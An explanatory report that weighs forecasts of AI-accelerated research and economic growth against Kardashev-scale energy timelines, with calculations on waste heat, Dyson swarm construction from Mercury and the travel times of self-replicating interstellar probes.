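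The 65 per cent pace in Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the 2025 predictions depends on how they average the results. Grouping predictions by category gives 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging them one by one gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this method a worse guide.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of 2027 alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected superintelligence even later, because they thought companies would add computing power and staff more slowly. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. A METR trial had since found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools.

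A two-year delay is small for a scenario about superintelligence, but the grading covers 2025, before AI was supposed to speed up research much. The date of superintelligence depends mostly on the tenfold speed-up the scenario predicts for 2027, which the 2025 results can't test.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the simplest version of the loop behind such a speed-up. In this version, AI systems do all the research, and doubling their number at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who double the quality again. If doubling the researchers less than doubles the quality, each round is weaker than the last and the speed-up ends. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the quality would at least double.

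In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to accelerate AI progress without companies adding staff or chips, even though people still do much of the work. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1. From Epoch's data, they estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. For the loop to keep its strength, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent more effort per point.

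The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools gave programmers little or no clear benefit. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold over those 16 points. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain.

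They acknowledge that the conclusion is fragile. They took the yearly tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study, but also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress a year when all parts of AI development are counted. Changing only that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point.

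Cunningham and colleagues report signs that the loop is getting stronger. In one Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programmes had grown 100-fold in six months.

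A faster loop could still stall, because testing ideas takes computing power and some algorithms help only in larger, more expensive models. Other improvements are limited. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check, and further gains then depend on progress on the rest.

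AI might also become much better at improving algorithms but not at nursing, construction or mining, in which case research would accelerate while the economy grew at its usual pace. Conversely, Hanson's factories would grow quickly once machines could do people's jobs, even if those machines never improved. The finding that the research loop is too weak therefore counts against the 2027 part of AI 2027 more than against an industrial explosion in later decades.

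### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could delay both kinds of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards are so large. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than with nuclear power, which regulators held back in many countries. They also cite England, which banned industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

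The English example shows that one country couldn't keep a technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about restrictions that many countries want, or about data centres, which are far harder to hide than blueprints. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Binder replies that restraint is unstable because a country that limits its growth falls behind any rival that doesn't.

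Adoption can be slow even without regulation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly. The evidence from businesses so far fits their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

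These firms were using AI as a tool for their staff, whereas the growth models describe AI that replaces staff. A company might need years to reorganise around a new tool but only weeks to take on a capable worker. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI will ever be that easy to employ, and surveys of today's firms can't settle the question.

In July 2026, some of the people behind AI 2027, including co-author Thomas Larsen, proposed a verified agreement between the United States, China and other major powers to slow the development of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wants this development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

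## Energy use and the dates for the Kardashev types

Kardashev's main calculation in his 1964 paper was how strong a signal would have to be for radio astronomers of the time to detect it, according to Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*. He defined Type I as having a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", and put its energy use at 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II would use the Sun's output, 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III would use the output of 10^11 Suns, 4 × 10^37 watts.

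Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. That is almost five times Kardashev's figure for Type I. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, notes that many later writers still place humanity below Type I because they use definitions that Kardashev never gave.

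### How Type I moved to 10^16 watts

The higher threshold comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1973 he proposed decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17 and so on. The usual formula for these steps is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. For today's 2 × 10^13 watts, log10 P is 13.3. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives a K value of 0.73.

Humanity's K value is 0.73. Each tenth of a point is a tenfold increase in power, so reaching Type I would take 500 times as much power as humanity uses now. All life on Earth scores 0.89, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). A Type I civilisation would therefore use about 13 times as much power as the entire biosphere.

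Kaku sets the threshold higher still, at all the sunlight that strikes the planet, which is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 17 times Sagan's figure. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin gives no number and defines Type I as "full mastery" of a planet's resources, a standard humanity has nearly met. Depending on the definition, humanity passed Type I decades ago, has almost reached it, or needs 500 or nearly 9,000 times as much power as it uses now.

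### How the growth rate sets the date

Suppose power use grows by a constant fraction g each year, from P1 today to P2 at the milestone. The number of years it takes is

t = ln(P2/P1) / ln(1 + g)

The table starts from 2 × 10^13 watts in 2026 and uses Sagan's thresholds. For Type I, P2/P1 is 500, and its natural logarithm is 6.21. At 1 per cent growth a year, dividing 6.21 by ln(1.01), which is 0.00995, gives a wait of about 625 years.

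| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Kardashev's assumption | 625 years (about 2650) | 2,940 years (about 4970) |
| 2.3% | World energy use in the decade to 2014, in Nielsen | 273 years (about 2300) | 1,290 years (about 3310) |
| 7% | Western economies around 1970 | 92 years (about 2120) | 430 years (about 2460) |
| 30% | Economists' threshold for explosive growth | 24 years (about 2050) | 110 years (about 2140) |

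The forecast depends mainly on the growth rate. Raising the rate from 1 to 2.3 per cent brings Type II forward by about 1,650 years. The starting point and the threshold matter far less because the formula uses only the logarithm of their ratio. At 2.3 per cent, a tenfold error in either one moves the date by about a century.

The last row applies only if AI causes explosive economic growth and energy use grows as fast as output. Even then, the formula does not include the time needed to build the power plants or collectors.

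Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* that if energy use grew by 2.6 per cent a year, humanity would need a galaxy's worth of power, the Type III level, by 4030. They reject this date as physically unreasonable, since nobody could settle the Milky Way in about a thousand years.

### The dates from Kardashev, von Hoerner and Kaku

Kardashev's figure of 3,200 years to reach Type II assumes that energy use grows by 1 per cent a year. At that rate, an increase from 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^26 watts, a factor of 10^14, takes about 3,240 years. His assumption was cautious, since Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that world energy use grew by about 2.6 per cent a year between 1850 and 2015. At 2.6 per cent, the same increase takes about 1,260 years.

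The German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner erred in the other direction. In 1975 he assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, a rate taken from western economies during a period of unusually strong growth, and expected humanity to need a Dyson swarm by about 2400. At that rate, world energy use would have grown 15-fold between 1975 and 2015, but it grew by about 2 per cent a year and little more than doubled. When Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated his calculation with 2.6 per cent, they got 2260 for Type I and 3140 for Type II, which is more than 700 years later than von Hoerner's date.

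HowStuffWorks gives Kaku's estimate that reaching Type I will take a "mere century". To reach Sagan's threshold for Type I in that time, energy use would have to grow by 6.4 per cent a year, which is close to von Hoerner's rate. At the 3 per cent growth that Future Timeline attributes to Kaku, it would take 210 years. Kaku's own definition sets a higher threshold, equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reaching it would take about 307 years at 3 per cent growth, or a century at 9.5 per cent.

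### Why one group's date moved by a century

Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has worked on two forecasts of when humanity will reach Type I, with dates a century apart. The first, *Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2022), gave a best estimate of 2371. It modelled fossil fuels separately from nuclear and renewable energy. According to Live Science's *Humans could become a truly interplanetary species within 200 years, physicists claim*, it assumed that nuclear and renewable energy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year and displace fossil fuels over 20 to 30 years. Jiang told the site that the date was uncertain by about 100 years.

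If total energy use grew by 2.5 per cent a year, it would reach Type I in about 250 years, but Jiang and colleagues put the date almost 350 years after their paper. The phase-out of fossil fuels probably explains most of the difference. If clean sources supply only a fifth of today's energy and eventually have to supply all of it, they must grow 2,500-fold instead of 500-fold. That would take about 317 years and give a date near 2340, or later if their starting share is smaller.

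The second forecast, by Jiang and Das, is 2271. They fitted an exponential curve to data on renewable energy and found growth of about 4 per cent a year. For nuclear power they tried a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, but it fitted the past data too closely to be useful, so they assumed steady growth of either 1.04 or 1.57 per cent a year instead. They also raised the threshold for Type I to 2.03 × 10^17 watts, based on the sunlight that potentially habitable planets receive from stars like the Sun.

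The results in Jiang and Das are inconsistent. With nuclear growth at 1.57 per cent, their table gives 2636 for reaching 10^16 watts and 2271 for reaching 2.03 × 10^17 watts. The higher threshold is therefore reached 365 years before the lower one, which is impossible. They explain that the average growth rate is also higher in the second case, which would make the date earlier, but the table gives the same rate for both.

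In their published formula, renewable energy alone reaches 10^16 watts in about 2256 and 2.03 × 10^17 watts in about 2331. Nuclear power hardly affects either date because it grows much more slowly. The formula also has a term for all other energy sources, but no values are given for it, so this check is inconclusive. It does suggest that the new threshold should have moved the forecast by about 40 years from 2371, not 100. The whole change comes from different assumptions, so the earlier date isn't evidence that humanity's progress has sped up.

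Jiang and Das date Type II to 3200–3500 in their abstract and to 2800–3200 in their conclusion. They say they have no complete theory for extending the energy forecast that far, so they use a combined index. It weights energy at 35 per cent, information and construction at 25 per cent each, and population at 15 per cent. Changing the weights by five percentage points shifts the dates by decades to a century.

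The information part of the index shows how hard these trends are to combine. Jiang and Das set the Type II threshold at about 10^54 bits processed a year, the most that a computer running on the Sun's entire output could manage at the high temperatures they assume. They extrapolate the growth in the world's data since 2010 and reach this threshold in 2274. The computers would therefore need roughly a Type II civilisation's energy about a thousand years before the forecast date for Type II.

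The next table converts the published dates into the steady growth each would need from 2026, using Sagan's thresholds throughout.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Published date | Growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Kaku, in HowStuffWorks | Within a century | At least 6.4% |
| Type I | Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 2260 | 2.7% |
| Type I | Jiang and Das | 2271 | 2.6% |
| Type I | Jiang and colleagues | 2371 | 1.8% |
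| Type II | An article on KurzweilAI | 2200 | 18% |
| Type II | Von Hoerner | About 2400 | 8.1% |
| Type II | Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 3140 | 2.7% |
| Type II | Jiang and Das | 3200–3500 | 2.0–2.5% |
| Type II | Kardashev | About 5200 | 0.9% |

The dates from Mullan and Haqq-Misra and from Jiang's two teams all depend on growth of between 1.8 and 2.7 per cent, close to the historical rate. They agree because they extend similar trends, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that growth will continue for centuries.

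### The machine-learning forecast to 2060

A forecast over a shorter period shows how much the dates for the Kardashev types depend on the shape of the energy-use curve. In *2060*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest on data from 66 countries, including economic output, population and climate. Economic output was the best predictor of energy use, with more than six times the influence of population, the next best. They then predicted energy use in 42 major countries and scaled up the total to estimate world energy use.

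World energy use is projected to reach 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, more than 50 per cent above the 2020 level, with a K value of 0.7474. Average growth is about 1.1 per cent a year, less than half the historical rate. The increase is nearly linear, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. If growth held steady at 1.1 per cent, the world would reach Type I in about 570 years. If it instead kept adding the same number of exajoules each year, it would take more than 35,000 years. The two curves are nearly the same over the next few decades, so it would be hard to tell from observations up to 2060 which one the world is following.

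Zhang and colleagues say that methods like theirs work as long as the structure of the energy system doesn't change much. They therefore tested a case where nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and has the same effect as the Second Industrial Revolution. In that case, K reaches 0.772 by 2100, against 0.753 without fusion. Even with fusion, the world would use only about 5 × 10^13 watts in 2100, half of one per cent of Type I. The model's inputs don't include human-level AI, so the forecast is a baseline for a world without an AI-driven boom.

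### The heat from a Type I civilisation

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, even when the machines are efficient. A motor turns electricity into motion, which friction then turns into heat. If a civilisation released 10^16 watts across the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres of surface, the heating would average about 20 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds roughly 4. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts current waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

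A simple energy balance gives the warming. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Q extra watts per square metre, its absolute temperature rises by a factor of

(1 + Q/240)^(1/4)

For Q = 20, the factor is 1.02. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, so it would warm by almost 6 °C. This warming would add to greenhouse warming, and the estimate leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice. As a check, Balbi and Lingam used this kind of model to estimate the warming from waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100. They got 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the simple model's estimates may be somewhat too low.

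Mullan and Haqq-Misra worked out the level of energy use at which the heat would become dangerous. They put the limit for people in the tropics at about 7 °C of warming, which corresponds to 1.2 × 10^16 watts from nuclear or fossil energy. For the planet as a whole they used 12 °C, or 2.2 × 10^16 watts.

| Yearly growth | Type I | 12 °C of warming, non-solar energy | 12 °C of warming, black solar collectors |
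|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2330 | 2370 | 2430 |
| 2.6% | 2260 | 2290 | 2330 |
| 7% | 2100 | 2120 | 2130 |

In every row, the date in the second column is no more than 40 years after the date for Type I. A civilisation that reached Type I on the Earth's surface by steady growth would have to stop growing almost at once.

Continued growth in energy use would eventually cancel gains in efficiency. Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. If engineers could cut the waste heat from each unit of energy tenfold, 1 per cent growth would cancel the gain in about 230 years, and 2.3 per cent growth would cancel it in about a century. At 30 per cent growth a year, waste heat would match today's greenhouse heating in 16 years, so it is a practical concern in the fastest AI scenarios.

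### Ways around the heat limit

Solar power avoids part of the problem because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from the roughly 30 per cent that the planet would otherwise have reflected to space. Perfect black collectors producing 10^16 watts would therefore add 6 watts per square metre, compared with 20 for nuclear power. Real panels at 20 per cent efficiency would have to absorb five times as much sunlight, and in the same simple model they would add about 30 watts per square metre. The model probably exaggerates this heating, because clouds do much of the reflecting and panels on dark ground absorb little more than the ground would.

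Collectors that reflect as much light as the surface they replace would cause no warming, but they would eventually run out of room. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that if energy use grows by 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, the collectors would cover the entire planet, including the oceans, between 2350 and 2460. People could also reflect sunlight away with particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in orbit, but running such a system would use energy, and the heat from growing energy use would eventually exceed what the system could offset.

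The more lasting way around the heat limit is to use the energy off the Earth. Factories and computers in space shed their heat into space, and their power still counts towards K. Power beamed down to the Earth would heat it like any other source. The heat limit suggests that much of a Type I civilisation's industry would already have to be off the Earth, whereas popular timelines usually have humanity master its planet before expanding into space. A date for Type I is therefore also a forecast about space industry.

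Energy use could also stop growing. Mullan and Haqq-Misra include an illustrative S-curve that levels off at 6.3 × 10^13 watts, about three times today's use. The curve fits the historical data adequately, and under it humanity never passes a K value of 0.78. They suggest that long-lived civilisations elsewhere may have limited their growth in this way, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of Type II or III. Another possible explanation is that civilisations are very rare, and a failed search can't show which explanation is right.

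### Whether energy use measures progress

The record gives some support to the S-curve. Energy use grew by an average of about 2.6 per cent a year from 1850 to 2015 but only 2 per cent from 1975 to 2015, and Zhang and colleagues expect about 1.1 per cent to 2060. Technology clearly kept advancing after 1975, so there is some evidence for Koberlein's point that efficiency lets technology advance without more energy, although total energy use has kept rising.

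Even the present score depends on what people count. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts energy use at 19.6 terawatts in 2021, more than Gurses' 19.0 for 2025, but the difference probably reflects accounting methods rather than a real fall. The same review finds K values for modern humanity from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the definition. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) warns against taking the scale's energy values literally and defends it as a rough guide to which civilisations astronomers could detect. Kardashev intended the scale for this purpose, and energy suits it well because even a civilisation that sends no signals gives off heat.

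Energy use is a poor guide to progress in computing, because AI systems have improved enormously while barely changing K. Gurses estimates that data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, which took about 130 gigawatts of fuel and other primary energy to produce. That is 0.7 per cent of the world's primary energy supply. If their use grew by 30 per cent a year, data centres would take 19 years to match humanity's current energy use.

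Sagan proposed a second scale, for the information a civilisation holds. If bits replace watts in the formula, his estimate for 1973 gives humanity a score of 0.8 or 0.9. More recent estimates reported by Centauri Dreams put humanity between 1.2 and 1.5, already past Type I. This score is flawed in its own way as a measure of progress, because a library of duplicate videos would raise it as much as a library of discoveries.

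The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size down through genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. On this scale, physicists who positioned single atoms in 1990 made a large advance with almost no effect on world energy use.

Gurses combines power with efficiency by counting how many operations a civilisation could perform each second. An operation here means setting one bit of matter, such as a switch in a chip, to a chosen value. The count is

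Ω = P / ε

where P is power and ε is the energy each operation takes. Since 1950, the energy for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude. On Gurses' index, that gain is worth 1.17 points, more than the whole distance from Type I to Type II. Kardashev's figure for 1964 gives a K value of 0.66, so growth in power has added only 0.07 since then.

Efficiency also has a limit, because erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. By Gurses' figures, today's chips use about 600,000 times the minimum at room temperature. Engineers could therefore multiply the world's computing by that factor without using more energy, and K would stay at 0.73. Beyond that point, more computing that erases bits would require colder machines or more power.

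## What physics allows for Dyson swarms and travel across the galaxy

The Type II dates based on growth rates leave out the time needed to build the collectors. Physics can set a lower bound on that time, and on the time needed to reach other stars. If a Dyson swarm takes at least 30 years to build, a team that starts in 2030 can't finish by 2050. That bound alone isn't a reason to expect a swarm by 2060, which would also require evidence that people will want one enough to pay for it.

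### Dyson's proposal

A civilisation that used all its star's light would give off the same amount of energy as heat. In his 1960 paper, Dyson therefore suggested that astronomers look for a dark object about as wide as the Earth's orbit, with a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin, glowing in the infrared at around 10 micrometres.

He also checked whether the work was possible. Taking apart and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter needs about 10^37 joules, the energy the Sun radiates in 800 years. Even builders who had the Sun's entire output today would need until about 2830 to finish his version of the project, unless they found another source of energy, such as fusing Jupiter's own hydrogen.

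Dyson meant the paper's "shell" as a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Many readers pictured it as solid, so he explained in a reply to letters the same year that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible", as *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts. He took the idea less seriously than his readers did, calling it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

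### Why a solid shell fails

A uniform hollow sphere exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, because the pulls from all directions cancel. The Sun's gravity would therefore pull people off the inner surface. At the Earth's distance, this pull is about 1/1,650 of the Earth's surface gravity. If the shell didn't spin, loose objects, air and oceans would fall into the Sun in about two months. Spinning the shell would press things against its equator but not its poles. The habitable inner surface in popular timelines therefore needs artificial gravity, which the shell in the *Star Trek* episode *Relics* has.

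The same cancellation means the Sun exerts no net force on the shell, so nothing keeps the shell centred, and a small push would start it drifting towards a collision. Wright shows that the pressure of sunlight also cancels for a closed shell of any shape. Engines could hold the shell in place but would need propellant. Wright estimates that a Jupiter-mass shell with a planet like Jupiter passing one Earth–Sun distance away would use up its own mass as propellant in about 200 years, even if the engines had all the Sun's power. If the planet were ten times as far away, this would take two million years. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the geometry.

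The stress is a harder problem. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) derives it from a small round cap of the shell, with thickness t, density ρ and angular radius θ, at distance r from a star of mass M. The star pulls the cap inwards with a force of GMπθ²tρ. The surrounding shell presses on the cap's rim, and because the shell is curved, part of that pressure points outwards, with a force of about 2πrθ²tS, where S is the stress. The two forces balance when

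S = GMρ / (2r)

Making the shell thicker doesn't reduce the stress, because the thickness cancels out of the calculation. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would need a strength of about 4 × 10^5 kilonewton-metres per kilogram. In *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025), Colin McInnes, a professor of space engineering, compares this with graphene, which has a strength of 5.7 × 10^4 and is about seven times too weak.

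Even a strong enough shell would buckle, as an empty drinks can does when someone stands on it. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick, with the density of water, would need to be a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known material. A much less dense shell 100 kilometres thick would need to be only 10,000 times stiffer, but it would weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun, and its own gravity would crush it.

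McInnes discusses how motors throughout the shell could sense a buckle and correct it before it spread. As FirstPrinciples explains, he also found that a rigid shell can stay centred on one star of a pair, because the second star's gravity holds it there. The Sun has no companion star, so this would not work for the shells in popular timelines. Building them later would not help either, because the problem is gravity.

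### Taking Mercury apart

A swarm avoids these problems because each collector follows its own orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how fast people could build one from the planet Mercury. They assumed machines can do any task people can, including building more machines, and chose simple values for everything else.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| First power source | One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
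| Sunlight turned into useful power | One third |
| Share of that power used to lift material | One tenth |
| Time to turn material into collectors in orbit | Five years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | Half |

The first panels receive about nine gigawatts of sunlight and deliver three gigawatts of power. Electromagnetic launchers use a tenth of that power, or 300 megawatts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes nine megajoules, so they can launch about a million tonnes into space each year. Half of this material makes more than 130 square kilometres of collectors at Armstrong and Sandberg's average of 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Five years later, these collectors start sending power back to Mercury, and the next round is over a hundred times larger.

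Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that completely dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. Collectors surrounding the Sun and working at one-third efficiency would supply 1.3 × 10^26 watts, just above the modern threshold for a Type II civilization.

The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time in a simplified version of this model. The simplified version uses Mercury's average lifting energy throughout. With the original assumptions, it gives 33 years, close to the published result.

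| Change to the model | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 33 years |
| Lifting takes 100 times as much energy | About 100 years |
| Each batch takes 50 years to process | About 225 years |
| Each batch takes 500 years to process | About 1,640 years |

Wasting energy makes little difference, because the exponential growth soon makes up for it. The time each round takes matters much more. The last row uses 500 years, the time a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would need to copy itself. The probe would spend most of that time collecting fusion fuel, so a solar-powered factory could be much faster. If each round did take 500 years, nobody could finish before about 3670.

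### Heat, lifting and automation

The published build time doesn't account for waste heat. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, the rest is about 1.6 × 10^31 joules, nearly all of which becomes heat. If machines on Mercury released most of this heat in the last four years of construction, the surface would have to be hotter than 12,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. The launchers would also have to throw about 35 kilograms from every square metre of the planet every second, while the ground sank beneath them. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that cooling the core is a concern but don't include it in their estimate.

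A Dyson swarm would not need all of Mercury, though. The lightest collectors in the paper are metal films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, or one thousandth of Mercury's mass, before counting the struts and generators. If workers lifted this mass over 30 years and processed it in orbit, and the launchers gave off heat equal to a tenth of the lifting energy, the extra heat would average about 4,000 watts per square metre, less than half the noon sunlight on Mercury. It is therefore thermally possible to build a thin swarm in decades, but not to dismantle the whole planet that quickly, as in the paper.

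Full automation is now the weakest assumption. In the simplified model, power doubles about every eight months once growth becomes steady. Mines, launchers and factories would have to multiply just as fast, but the model includes only energy and collectors. Binder's estimate that an economy with free labour could double in about a year is based on industries on Earth, which already have suppliers for every part. On Mercury, the machines would have to make their own bearings and computer chips.

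*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, similarly points out that having raw material nearby in space doesn't give anyone the ability to manufacture things from it. Even a lunar power station would need machines that can position parts, connect them, inspect the joints and recover from failures. Some parts might be easier to make than others. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that solar cells dominate in space for historical reasons, and that mirrors could instead concentrate sunlight on a device that turns heat into electricity.

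Known physics would let self-replicating factories build a thin swarm within decades. One article's date of 2200 for a Type II civilization is therefore possible if such factories are operating on Mercury by the mid-22nd century, though nobody has yet built one on Earth.

### A smaller swarm, and the cost of keeping one

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) proposed a much smaller project at Mars. He estimated that construction could begin by 2040 and that, within 50 years of starting, 5.5 billion satellites could match the world's 2019 energy use. He preferred Mars to Mercury because it is cooler and easier to reach. Going into orbit at Mars takes a change in speed of 2.8 kilometres per second, compared with 12.6 at Mercury.

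Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Smith used 1.88, which is the length of Mars's year in Earth years, so he calculated that sunlight there is 23 times weaker than at Mercury, when it is about 15 times weaker. The correction favours his plan, but the swarm would still supply only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. That would double humanity's energy supply and raise its K value by 0.03. A civilisation could therefore build a "Dyson swarm" and remain far below Type I.

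A full swarm would also need constant upkeep. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that it needs orbits at many angles to catch light going in every direction. Those orbits cross, and one collision makes fragments that cause more collisions. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) repeats the estimate that building a swarm from Mercury could take decades, but warns that preventing these cascades may be infeasible over long periods.

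In *Ground to Dust* (2025), Lacki considers whether robots could maintain a swarm for millions of years. They would have to replace themselves and collect the debris, but light pressure would blow the finest dust away. Steering also uses propellant, so the swarm would slowly lose mass. These losses don't delay when a civilisation could first reach Type II, but they limit how long it could stay there.

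Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes McInnes's "Dyson bubble" of separate discs, which might need less steering because the discs can keep their positions without active control. Sunlight can hold up a surface that weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square metre, roughly as thin as the finest gold leaf. That is a tenth of the weight of the iron film, so the bubble would need very little material but much better manufacturing.

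### How small a probe would have to be

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed using the swarm's power to launch self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so they would carry fuel only for braking. On arrival, each probe would land on an asteroid, unfold solar collectors and begin to build.

Braking from such speeds takes so much fuel that whether the plan is practical depends on the mass of the replicator, the part that does the copying. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. To support this, they pointed to the acorn, which weighs about one gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of Freitas's design. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to run to power all the launches.

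| Braking engine | Speed | Mass of a probe with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 30 grams | Launch time, 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of light | 5 kilograms | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title therefore depend on the 30-gram replicator. An acorn grows in soil with air and water, but the replicator would have to extract metals from an asteroid and build a factory. No known law of physics forbids such a device, but nobody has a design for one. With Freitas's heavier and much more detailed design, the launches would take thousands of years instead of hours.

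Dust is another danger. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules. At 97 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of three billionths of a gram carries that much energy. At 10 per cent, the grain would have to be about 600 times heavier. The Milky Way is much dustier than the space between galaxies, where the paper's probes would spend most of their journey, so a fast ship heading for the galactic centre would be at greater risk.

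### The speed limit on Type III

Humanity could not reach Type III by the year 3000 under known physics. Ships that left today would have travelled less than 1,000 light years by then, and only about ten million stars lie within that distance. Type III needs the output of about 2.6 billion Suns. Kardashev's figure of 5,800 years, derived from a growth rate, is also too short for ships to cross the galaxy.

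If Future Timeline's self-replicating ships leave in 2200, they have 27,800 years to reach the galactic centre by the year 30,000. If the centre is 27,000 light years away, they must average 97 per cent of the speed of light. At the site's upper figure of 28,000 light years, they would have to travel faster than light. Even at almost the speed of light, the shorter trip would leave only about 800 years to spare, enough for one stop to copy themselves at Freitas's rate.

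The table gives arrival dates for ships that leave in 2200. It puts the galaxy's centre 27,000 light years away and its far edge 77,000. In the last column, the ships stop every ten light years and spend 500 years making copies.

| Cruising speed | Centre, without stops | Far edge, without stops | Centre, with stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of light | 30,000 | 82,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10% of light | 272,000 | 772,000 | 1.6 million |
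| 1% of light | 2.7 million | 7.7 million | 4.1 million |

If probes stop often to copy themselves, they spend more time copying than travelling at either of the higher speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this by having each settled system send probes to very many stars at once, so that probes reach nearly every star after only two or three rounds of copying. Travel then takes up most of the time needed to settle the galaxy.

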